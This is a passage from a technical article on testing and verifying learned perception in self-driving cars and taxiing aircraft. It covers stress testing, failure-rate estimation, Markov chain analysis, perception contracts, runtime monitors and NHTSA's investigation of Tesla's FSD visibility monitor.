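An optimiser that only looks for low scores may find failures that hardly matter. For instance, another driver can always swerve into the car's lane at the last moment, and no classifier could prevent that collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure, multiplying the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of the sequence.

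The search works like a game against the system. At each step, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's manoeuvre, and receives a reward:

- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the algorithm gets the highest reward for causing a failure through likely events. Until it finds a failure, the miss distance guides the search.

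In the braking example, six missed frames in a row cause a collision. If the classifier has an independent 10% chance of missing each frame, the probability of six misses is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Suppose low sun occurs in 1% of approaches and raises the miss rate to 50%. The probability of low sun followed by six misses is then 0.01 × 0.5⁶, or about one in 6,400. The log probabilities sum to −13.8 in ordinary light and −8.8 in low sun, so the algorithm scores the low-sun failure higher. An engineer would know to address low sun first.

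The result depends on the probabilities the tester supplies. If the tester's model left out the link between low sun and missed frames, the search would report six unrelated misses as the most likely failure and underestimate the danger. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent given the simulation's current state, so that state has to include any lasting cause, such as low sun.

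Researchers searched simulated flights for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They could not see the inner workings of the compiled program, but the search only needed to run it, so the method also suits learned classifiers. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

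In several of the near-collisions, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to a warning. The aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one, so it climbed towards the other. Other near-collisions happened only if a pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised, which pilots rarely do. Although the search returned the most likely failure it could find in each encounter, some of these failures were still very unlikely.

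*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied adaptive stress testing to software that predicts an aircraft's path. The method found more failures than the baseline methods did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two versions of a system. The algorithm runs both at once and earns its reward when only one fails. After retraining a classifier, a developer could use this to look for scenes that the old version handles safely but the new one does not.

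### From failures to a failure rate

Neither the 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters nor the 9.1% of taxiing runs that left the runway is an accident rate. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a collision, and the algorithm then steered them towards one. The taxiing runs were random, but they weighted all starting positions within 8 m of the centre line equally, and real aircraft do not start evenly spread across that range.

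To estimate a rate, the tester could draw scenes with the frequencies they have on real roads and count the failures. The number of runs needed is roughly

(1 − *P*) / (*P* × *r*²)

where *P* is the failure probability and *r* is the acceptable error as a share of *P*. For a failure probability of one in 1,000 and an error of 1%, this gives about ten million runs, the figure in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019).

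Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous scenes more often than they occur and then correcting for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scene *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimate from *n* runs is

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum over all failed runs of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

If the tester simulates a scene fifty times more often than it occurs naturally, each run of that scene gets a weight of one fiftieth. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) gives a short derivation showing that this correction is exact on average.

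Suppose that low sun occurs in 1% of approaches and that the car fails in 10% of those and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then one in 1,000. If the tester simulates low sun in half of the runs, the car fails in 5% of them, and the formula above gives 190,000 runs instead of ten million. About 9,500 of these fail. Each failure counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 9,500 × 0.02 / 190,000, which is again one in 1,000.

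The test must still include every kind of scene in which the classifier can fail. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states this condition for crashes during overtaking. A tester who simulated only low sun would need even fewer runs but would never see a failure at night. The other half of the runs covers the other scenes, but each failure there counts as 0.99/0.5, or about 2, which is about a hundred times as much as a failure in low sun. In a test of only 1,000 runs, one such failure would triple the estimate. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that importance sampling may not give an accurate estimate when the number of tests is strictly limited.

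The example also depends on the tester knowing which conditions are dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system on a simulated motorway, using a method that adapted its choice of scenes as it ran. It was 2 to 20 times as fast as sampling ordinary traffic. That speedup is useful, but well short of the 53-fold reduction in the example.

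Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed but cannot correct a wrong *p*(*x*). If low sun occurs in 2% of real approaches instead of 1%, the true rate in the example is twice the estimate, no matter how many runs the tester adds.

### Whether simulated failures happen on a real track

A failure found in simulation might be caused by the simulator itself. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked for this with a real car at a test site in California. They scanned the site to build a simulated copy. The car ran the Apollo driving software and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated.

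Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform. Setting up took eight people half a day.

| Result in the simulator | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
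| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car braked, then crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. The search was clearly useful for choosing track tests, since random selection would be expected to find about one unsafe case in fifty. But eight runs of two cases are too few to estimate reliably how many simulated failures recur on the track.

The simulator also understated the danger in some cases. In one, the car stayed at least 5.85 m from the dummy in simulation but came within 1.94 m of it on the track. Results also varied widely when the same case was repeated on the track, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. In one case, the minimum distance ranged from 3 m to 14 m.

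To remove that difference, Fremont and colleagues entered the timings they had measured on the track into the simulator and ran it again. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. Five simulations with identical settings also differed from one another, though much less than they differed from the track results. The researchers conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

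The researchers replayed the data from the six unsafe runs and attributed only one, the collision, to perception. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner alternated between giving way and going first. A more accurate detector would probably not have prevented those four.

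Ul Haq and colleagues examined the effect of image realism separately. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of a real recording that had similar steering angles, then compared each of their three steering models' average errors on the two. The errors differed by no more than 2.5° in 95.6% of pairs for Autumn, 96.7% for Komanda and 66.3% for Chauffeur. Whenever Chauffeur's errors differed by more than that, the larger error was on the simulated images, perhaps because the model had learned to rely on the texture of real ones. Searching for failures in a simulator would then find some that do not occur on the road.

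Ul Haq and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. A steering error of 2.5° is enough to take a car out of its lane, so two results that agree to within 2.5° can still differ in whether the car stays in its lane. The real recording contained only sunny weather, so the comparison provides no evidence about simulated rain, snow or fog.

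Developers have also begun to produce test scenes with generative models, which learn from recordings to create images or video. These can look more like camera footage than ordinary computer graphics do. But in an ordinary simulator, the program places the pedestrian, so the correct label is known. In generated video, a pedestrian might vanish for half a second because of a flaw in the generator, and a classifier that reported no pedestrian would then be right. An optimiser searching for low scores could easily collect such flaws. Realistic images also don't ensure that a generated car brakes realistically on a wet road, so developers would still need track tests like those in California.

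### What an empty search shows

If a search finds a failure, engineers can replay it and look for the cause, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that in the encounters where their algorithm found no near-collision, either none was possible or the algorithm missed one. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who calculated probabilities for the taxiing system instead of searching for failures, similarly note that VerifAI can find counterexamples but gives no guarantees.

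If 4,000 random runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in 1,300 would fail in that simulator with those frequencies of scenes. Runs chosen by an optimiser don't support this bound, because the optimiser may have spent most of them on variations of a few scenes. Optimiser-chosen runs may still be better at finding a rare failure, so testers have reason to do both and report the results separately.

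Neither kind of run can reveal a problem caused by something the simulator leaves out. When Fremont, Chiu and colleagues switched off the shadows, the aircraft's trouble on clear afternoons disappeared from the results. If their simulator could not draw shadows, no number of runs would have revealed that problem.

The requirement and the length of the run also limit what a search can find. Lee and colleagues' simulations end as soon as a failure occurs, so a similar search for collisions would miss harm that follows the impact, such as the dragging in San Francisco. Testers can extend the run and add a requirement such as "after a collision, the car stays still", but only if someone has already thought of that hazard.

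## Calculating and proving bounds on the closed loop

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. To rule out a failure, or at least calculate how likely it is, engineers need an analysis that covers every possible run of the system. They have methods for this for steering controllers and aircraft motion, but the camera and the classifier are harder to analyze.

A proof that Boeing's experimental taxiing aircraft always stays on the taxiway should cover only the images that its camera could take from each position, in any weather and light, but nobody can define that set precisely. The aircraft's neural network receives images of 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 216,000 numbers. A proof that covered every combination of these numbers at every position would fail, because the combinations include a perfect picture of the centre line even when the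 aircraft is next to the grass.

The network's size is another obstacle. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for proving properties of neural networks generally work only for networks of modest size. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that researchers have proved closed-loop safety for systems with only a few sensor readings. They also cite a method for camera-guided cars, but it covers only one 3D scene and one camera model.

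### Replacing the classifier with its error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the images out of the analysis:

1. They sort the test images by the true state of the aircraft, meaning its position and heading when the camera took the picture.
2. They run the network on the images for each state and count its answers. This gives one row of a confusion matrix per state, and dividing by the row's total gives the probability of each answer.
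3. They replace the camera and the network with a random component that gives answers with these probabilities. The controller and the aircraft's motion stay in the model.

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, regardless of how the aircraft reached its current state.

An illustrative example needs only three states: the aircraft is at the centre of the runway, at the edge, or off the runway. At each step, a correct label returns the aircraft to the centre or keeps it there, and an error moves it one state outwards. The classifier makes an error with probability *e*₀ at the centre and *e*₁ at the edge. If *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the expected numbers of steps before the aircraft leaves the runway, starting from the centre and from the edge, then

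*T*₀ = 1 + (1 − *e*₀) × *T*₀ + *e*₀ × *T*₁

*T*₁ = 1 + (1 − *e*₁) × *T*₀

The 1 in each equation counts the current step. The second equation has no term for an error because the aircraft is then off the runway and the count stops. Solving the two equations gives

*T*₀ = (1 + *e*₀) / (*e*₀ × *e*₁)

The table compares two classifiers with invented error rates.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
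| Error rate at the centre | 5% | 3% |
| Error rate at the edge | 10% | 50% |
| Overall error rate in operation | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Expected steps before leaving the runway | 210 | 69 |
| Chance of leaving within 20 steps | 9% | 25% |

Classifier B makes errors less often in operation than classifier A, but the aircraft leaves the runway three times as soon. With either classifier, the aircraft spends over 95% of its time at the centre, so the overall error rate mostly reflects performance there. Errors at the edge are a small share of the total, but each one takes the aircraft off the runway. Halving the error rate at the edge doubles the expected time on the runway, and halving it at the centre has nearly the same effect. Developers of classifier B would probably find it easier to halve the 50% error rate at the edge than the 3% rate at the centre.

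The mix of images in the test set doesn't bias the result as it would an overall accuracy score, because each row has its own total and the chain determines how often the aircraft reaches the edge. Having too few edge images only makes the error rate there less certain.

### The calculation for Boeing's aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to 11,108 images from Boeing. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands across the taxiway, each 3.2 m wide, and its heading into three bands of about 23° each. They counted it as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 8 m from the centre line or turned more than 35° away from it. The table gives the network's heading estimates as percentages of each row.

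| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the network was right in 70% of images, but its errors were mostly in one direction. It often placed the heading further left than it was. Such errors can add up, and a Markov chain accounts for this because it keeps the rows separate.

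The researchers started the aircraft on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and used PRISM, a program that analyses Markov chains, to calculate the probability of each failure. A calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. They considered a short run enough because another part of the system sets waypoints along the route, and the network only guides the aircraft from one to the next.

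These probabilities depend on error rates measured on a limited number of images. In the three-state example, suppose classifier A's rates came from 50 errors in 1,000 centre images and 10 errors in 100 edge images. The 95% confidence intervals are then 3.7% to 6.5% for centre images and 4.9% to 17.6% for edge images, and the expected time on the runway could be from about 90 to 570 steps. With 1,000 edge images and the same 10% error rate, the range narrows to 135 to 340 steps.

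For the real network, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities with a program called FACT, which uses the counts in the confusion matrix. They covered only four steps because longer runs exceeded their two-hour limit. In their charts, the intervals stay below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for turning too far. Even a 1% chance of failure in four steps would be far too high for an aircraft in service. The intervals also leave out errors that the test never recorded. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the rule of three, it could still do so as often as once in 700 images.

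The researchers then added a runtime guard, which checks values inside the network for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and after a set number of failed images in a row it hands over to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot. About 82% of the images passed, and the network was more accurate on those. In the model, the guard reduced the probability of both failures and narrowed the confidence intervals, and the system rarely handed over. The low handover rate partly reflects the assumption that each new image passes or fails independently of the last, which would not hold if low sun made images fail.

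Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their results as an "average-case" analysis. Boeing's system was still at an early stage, so the company was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. Boeing began retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

### When bad light lasts

The analysis assumes that the camera takes each image independently, from a range of conditions that doesn't change over time. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it a challenging task for future research. In practice, errors often share a cause that lasts for several steps, so the chain's result can be far too optimistic.

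Suppose that glare causes classifier A's errors at the centre, is still there when the aircraft reaches the edge, and makes the classifier wrong half the time there. The measured error rate at the edge may still be 10%, because most of the edge images in the test set have no glare. But the aircraft reaches the edge only in glare, so the relevant rate is 50%. The expected time on the runway then falls from 210 steps to 42, although the measured error rates at the centre and edge have not changed.

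Watson and colleagues addressed part of this problem. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then built a separate Markov chain for each condition and ran it for 20 steps before the light could change. They also used a confusion matrix for position and heading together, whereas the earlier taxiing analysis by Păsăreanu and colleagues had treated errors in the two as independent.

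The table shows the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps. Each figure is the highest value for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting in each half of the run | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
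| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses the earlier method, which mixes the two sets of images. Its result is ten times too high for a run in bright light and little more than half the true figure for a run in the dark. An airport that allowed the system to operate only in bright light would therefore do much better than the mixed figure, provided the system could reliably tell when the light was bad.

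In a second example, a simulated model racing car with a lidar had a probability of failure of up to 34% on four left turns in a row and 7% on four right turns. A single confusion matrix for all turns would not have shown this difference.

An operator usually doesn't know in advance how often the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore also derived a limit that holds for any order of conditions. Suppose the probability of failure in one 20-step stretch is at most *ε*, whatever the light, for any aircraft that starts within a certain range of conditions. If the aircraft that haven't failed are still within that range at the end, the next stretch has the same limit. Over *k* stretches,

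probability of failure ≤ 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*

If *ε* is 3%, for example, the limit for ten stretches is 26%. The true probability may be much lower, because *ε* has to cover the worst lighting and the worst permitted start in every stretch.

This work relaxes the independence assumption only for conditions that an expert has listed and that have separate images. Within a bright stretch, the model still draws each image independently from the bright set. If a patch of worn paint confused the network for five steps in a row, the real risk would be higher than the calculated one.

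### Differences within a state and between places

A Markov chain also assigns the same error rate to every situation within a state. Suppose one state in the braking car's model covers pedestrians between 20 and 30 m away, and the classifier misses 2% of them at 20 m and 20% at 30 m. The average miss rate for the state may be about 11%, but an approaching car enters the state at 30 m, where the miss rate is almost twice as high.

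*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for an automatic braking system whose detector only reports whether an obstacle is present. They replaced each probability in the chain with a range and calculated the worst result that the ranges allow. Each range covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of images and the estimated variation in the detector's performance within the state. They proved that, with high probability, the resulting estimate does not overstate the system's safety. In tests with a modern object detector in the CARLA simulator, the estimates did not overstate safety, while those from simpler methods did.

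Engineers can also make the states smaller, but each state then needs its own test images. Dividing the road ahead of the braking car into 50 distances and 10 positions across it gives 500 states. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every state takes about 300 images per state, or 150,000 in total, without accounting for differences in clothing or light. The state should also include the number of detections the tracker has already counted, because braking depends on it. This multiplies the number of states but requires no new images, since the count doesn't affect what the camera sees.

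Computing time was less of a problem in Watson and colleagues' examples. The racing car's state included its position, heading and time on the current section of track, which gave up to about 61,000 combinations, and preparing the analysis took six minutes. They could collect enough sensor readings because they simulated the lidar. Collecting real photographs of pedestrians in every position would be much harder for a developer.

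Moving the system to a new place can invalidate all the measured error rates. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each error rate in the chain a range, and calculates a minimum probability of safety that holds for every set of rates within those ranges. It then uses data from the new place to estimate the probability that the error rates there also lie within the ranges.

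Suppose classifier A's error rate at the edge ranges from 4.9% to 17.6%, as in the earlier example, and a new airport supplies 30 edge images with six errors. If the analyst starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, the probability that the new airport's true rate falls in that range is only about 30%. The original safety figure may still hold there, but the analyst can have little confidence in it. This check requires data from the new airport before the system operates there. Peper and colleagues also model the surroundings as a new random draw at every step, so their method doesn't solve the problem of lasting glare.

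### Safety proofs from error bounds

Another approach uses a perception contract, which sets a non-probabilistic limit on the perception error in each region of the state space. The limit must be tight enough that the system stays safe under any errors within it, and loose enough to include the network's actual errors.

Suppose that at each step the controller moves the taxiing aircraft 1 m towards the side where it estimates the centre line to be. If the aircraft is within 7 m of the line, no error can take it beyond 8 m in one step, so the contract can allow any error there. Between 7 and 8 m, the estimate must place the aircraft on the correct side of the line, which it will if the error is less than 7 m. If the errors always stay within these limits, an aircraft that starts within 8 m of the line stays within 8 m however long it taxis. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent,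 so it holds even if they all have the same cause.

The weak point is showing that the limits always hold. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) explain in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that researchers have used such contracts to prove that a camera-guided car stays in its lane. Those researchers proved the first condition mathematically but could check the second only against data. A single error beyond the limit invalidates the guarantee, and as Watson and colleagues point out, contracts don't show how unsafe a system is when that happens. In the three-state example, the contract would forbid any error at the edge. Classifiers A and B would both fail it, although one keeps the aircraft on the runway three times as long as the other.

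Miao and colleagues also used the idea to correct errors at run time. Their program takes the network's estimate, works out which true states could have produced it, and passes the most dangerous of these to the controller. They tested it on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement, for example by leaving its lane. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and increased the time to complete the task by an average of 2.8%.

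They suggest that the other 12 scenarios failed because the network's errors exceeded the limits the program had learned from data. The 73% success rate therefore depends on how well that data covered the conditions in the test. The rate also doesn't measure how the correction affects runs that were already safe.

### A generative model in place of the camera

Engineers can also keep the network in the analysis and replace only the camera, using a generative model trained to produce an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that represent other differences in appearance. Joining this model to the original network gives a single network with a few inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Proof methods can then cover every combination of those inputs within a given range.

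Păsăreanu and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer that applied this to aircraft taxiing. Katz and colleagues used a small controller network and images of only 128 pixels to make the calculation feasible. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for every image the generative model can produce. This proof is a stronger result than a probability because it covers the worst sequence of those images as well as the typical one.

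Păsăreanu and colleagues object that nothing proves the generative model covers every real image. Katz and colleagues recognised the problem and measured how much of the range of plausible images their model could reproduce. Even a model with a high score could miss rare images, on which a classifier is most likely to fail.

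## Runtime monitors and fallback behaviour

Searches, calculations and proofs cover only the conditions that engineers simulated or measured before deployment. A runtime monitor checks the classifier or its input data during operation and, when the check fails, triggers a fallback such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the designs for systems that rely on learned perception. Most of the studies it reviews try to detect errors, and few examine what the system should do after detecting one.

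### What a monitor computes

A monitor computes a score from the classifier's input, internal values or output, or from another sensor's readings, and compares the score with a threshold.

Many designs check for unfamiliar inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on images of clear-weather roads rebuilds similar images well and others badly, so the monitor uses the difference between the original and rebuilt images as a score for how unfamiliar the input is. Researchers have used this method in a simulator to detect changes in the weather before a self-driving car misbehaved.

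A classifier can get unfamiliar images right and familiar ones wrong. For example, it may recognise a pedestrian in falling snow and miss another on a clear day. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to judge monitors by how many of the classifier's errors they detect. Judged this way, most detectors of unfamiliar inputs in an earlier benchmark by Ferreira missed many errors and raised many false alarms.

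A confidence threshold is simpler. Most classifiers end with a step that converts raw scores into percentages that add up to 100, and the monitor rejects a label whose percentage is too low. But a classifier whose only labels are car and truck still divides the 100% between them when shown a dog, and one of them may get 99%. A more informative method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, 20 runs in succession take 0.2 s, or two of the five spare frames in the braking example.

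Monitors can also compare successive outputs. Pedestrians don't vanish for a tenth of a second and reappear, so one design raises an alarm when a detected object does. A similar check on labels could have raised an alarm in Tempe. But if a classifier misses a woman in a dark poncho in every frame, its outputs are consistent and these checks raise no alarm.

A second sensor can reveal some classifier errors. Researchers have used lidar to check a network that divides camera images into regions such as road and vehicles, and a second camera to find objects that a detector had missed. These checks work for positions and shapes but not for categories that depend on meaning. A lidar can show that something large is at the kerb, but not that it is a school bus with its red lights flashing.

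### The monitor's own errors

A monitor of this kind is itself a classifier that labels outputs "reliable" or "unreliable". It can accept a wrong output (a miss) or reject a correct one (a false alarm).

Researchers often report the share of errors that a monitor detects when its threshold accepts 95% of correct outputs. At ten frames a second, a monitor that rejects the other 5% raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, which drivers would not tolerate. A more lenient threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Waiting for several alarms in a row leaves less time to brake, as do the confirmation rules discussed earlier.

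The monitor's misses do the most harm when they coincide with the classifier's errors. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of errors in a test with almost no low sun, but only 20% in low sun, because glare hides the details that both networks use. If half of the dangerous errors on the road happen in low sun, the monitor detects 55% of them. Training both networks on the same images makes such shared failures more likely, since both then lack examples of the same conditions. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data can still learn different features, so the monitor may not flag an image on which the classifier fails.

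A monitor can create errors of its own. SMIRK's anomaly detector wrongly rejected a construction worker, which was dangerous because SMIRK treats a rejected object as if nothing were there.

### A simple controller that takes over

In the Simplex design, engineers do not need to trust the learned component. A switch chooses between the learned controller, which is capable but unverified, and a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. At each step, the switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over one step later. If not, the switch hands control to the simple controller immediately.

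For the braking car, the simple controller would brake as hard as it can. At 50 km/h the car needs 13.8 m to stop, and it travels another 1.4 m before the next check a tenth of a second later. Ignoring the delay in the brakes, the switch must therefore hand control to the simple controller when an obstacle is 15.2 m ahead, whatever the learned controller was about to do. The proof covers every possible error of the learned controller.

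Simplex does not protect against errors in the distance its switch uses. If that distance comes from a classifier that has missed a pedestrian, the switch calculates that the road is clear. A factory robot can avoid this by stopping for anything its laser detects within braking distance. Ferreira and colleagues argue that the same rule would be too conservative for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser alone cannot distinguish the two. They consider adapting Simplex to learned perception valuable but difficult, because few simple controllers for such systems can work without learned perception.

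### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss

In work that the survey summarises, Guérin and colleagues proposed three measures that show whether a monitor makes the whole system safer, which detection rates do not. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains with the monitor in place, and availability loss is the service lost because of the monitor.

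Suppose that a driverless shuttle makes a million trips, and that on 100 of them its classifier makes an error that would cause a collision. The monitor detects 80 of these errors, but 20 of those alarms come too late to prevent the collision. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. The shuttle stops in its lane after every alarm. On quiet streets, one stop in 1,000 causes another vehicle to hit the shuttle, and on a fast road one stop in 100 does.

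| | Quiet streets | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions without the monitor | 100 | 100 |
| Collisions after errors the monitor misses | 20 | 20 |
| Collisions after late alarms | 20 | 20 |
| Collisions caused by stopping | 10 | 101 |
| Residual hazard (collisions with the monitor) | 50 | 141 |
| Safety gain (collisions avoided overall) | 50 | −41 |
| Availability loss (trips stopped by false alarms) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

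The same monitor halves the number of collisions on quiet streets but increases it by 40% on the fast road. Dangerous errors are so rare that over 99% of the alarms are false, and nearly all the collisions caused by stopping follow false alarms. The monitor causes more collisions than it prevents once more than about one stop in 170 leads to a collision. The table counts all collisions equally, but a developer would also have to consider how severe they are.

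### Monitors inside working loops

Testers can measure these quantities by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. Stocco and colleagues did this for a self-driving car in separate work that the survey describes. They counted the failures the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

The survey also covers a study by Cofer and colleagues that combined four monitors for a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The monitors drew on other sensors, conventional image processing and a check for unfamiliar images, and the fallback was emergency braking. In the experiments, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway in every case where the network would have steered it off. This is a large safety gain, but the result means little without the number of unnecessary stops, because a monitor that braked all the time would do equally well. Braking also suits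 a taxiing aircraft better than most vehicles because the aircraft moves slowly enough to stop in a short distance.

A drone making an emergency landing has to come down somewhere. Guérin and colleagues combined three monitors for this task: Monte Carlo dropout, a higher-resolution look at parts of the scene, and a check based on a hierarchy of categories. They gave every possible landing zone a safety score and compared the landing system with and without the monitors. This is a better test than counting detected errors, because it gives no credit for detecting errors in zones where the drone would never have landed.

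Miao and colleagues' correction method for simulated cruise control changes the network's state estimate at every step instead of waiting for an alarm. They drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and network estimates. They then trained a second network to list the true states that could lie behind a given estimate. The program removes any state from which the controller is not known to keep the car safe, then picks the most dangerous of the rest. For example, if the detector reports a vehicle 40 m ahead, and such reports have come from true distances of 25 to 45 m, the controller acts as if the vehicle were 25 m away.

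Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe, provided the list always includes the true state. In their test data it did so for 91.2% of the estimates, so the guarantee does not hold for the other 8.8%. The correction prevented all 15 violations with one steering controller, 12 of 15 with another, and 6 of 15 with the third, although the perception networks, tracks and weather were the same. Some controllers may steer the car more often into states that the list leaves out.

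The correction caused no violations in the nine clear-weather scenarios that were safe without it. But the program receives only the estimate, not the weather, so it is about as cautious in clear weather as in fog. The corrected car took 1.0% to 4.6% longer than a car with perfect perception in clear weather, and 1.0% to 5.2% longer in the successful runs in fog and rain.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

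The largest public case of a monitor under investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, which a driver must supervise. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk's explanation that the cameras had become so good that radar only made the combined signal noisier. At the same time, Tesla added a monitor by software update. This "degradation detection system" is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

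On 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four crashes. By March 2026 it had counted nine, in which one person died and another was injured.

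In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or dust in the air, or it alerted the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the perception system and its monitor had failed on the same images.

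According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, and the analysis implies that it would probably have made no difference in the other six. The nine crashes don't provide a detection rate, because a file of crashes would not normally include drives on which the monitor warned the driver in time. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

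On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can provide the basis for seeking a recall, according to Transport Topics. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will examine six more recent incidents. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In July, the agency sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them ask for what an engineer would need to evaluate any monitor:

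- the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms for two versions of the monitor, with their thresholds
- the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust
- the time between an obstruction coming into view and the monitor recognising it, and the further time until the alert and the handover
- any increase in misses that resulted from reducing unnecessary braking in poor visibility

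The letter also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. If the driver doesn't notice a correct alarm, the result is the same as a miss. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras.

Tesla has presented the visibility problem as largely solved. On an April 2025 earnings call, it announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The letter quotes a post in which Musk said FSD "can operate in all conditions" and asks Tesla whether such statements match what the system can do.

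The company's broader defence is its collision rate. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with its estimate of about 699,000 miles for the average US driver. The advantage falls from roughly sevenfold to about two and a half times when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have features such as emergency braking active. Even the smaller figure is an average over all conditions. FSD could be safer than a human driver overall and still fail to warn of glare, so NHTSA can't answer its question from the collision rate.

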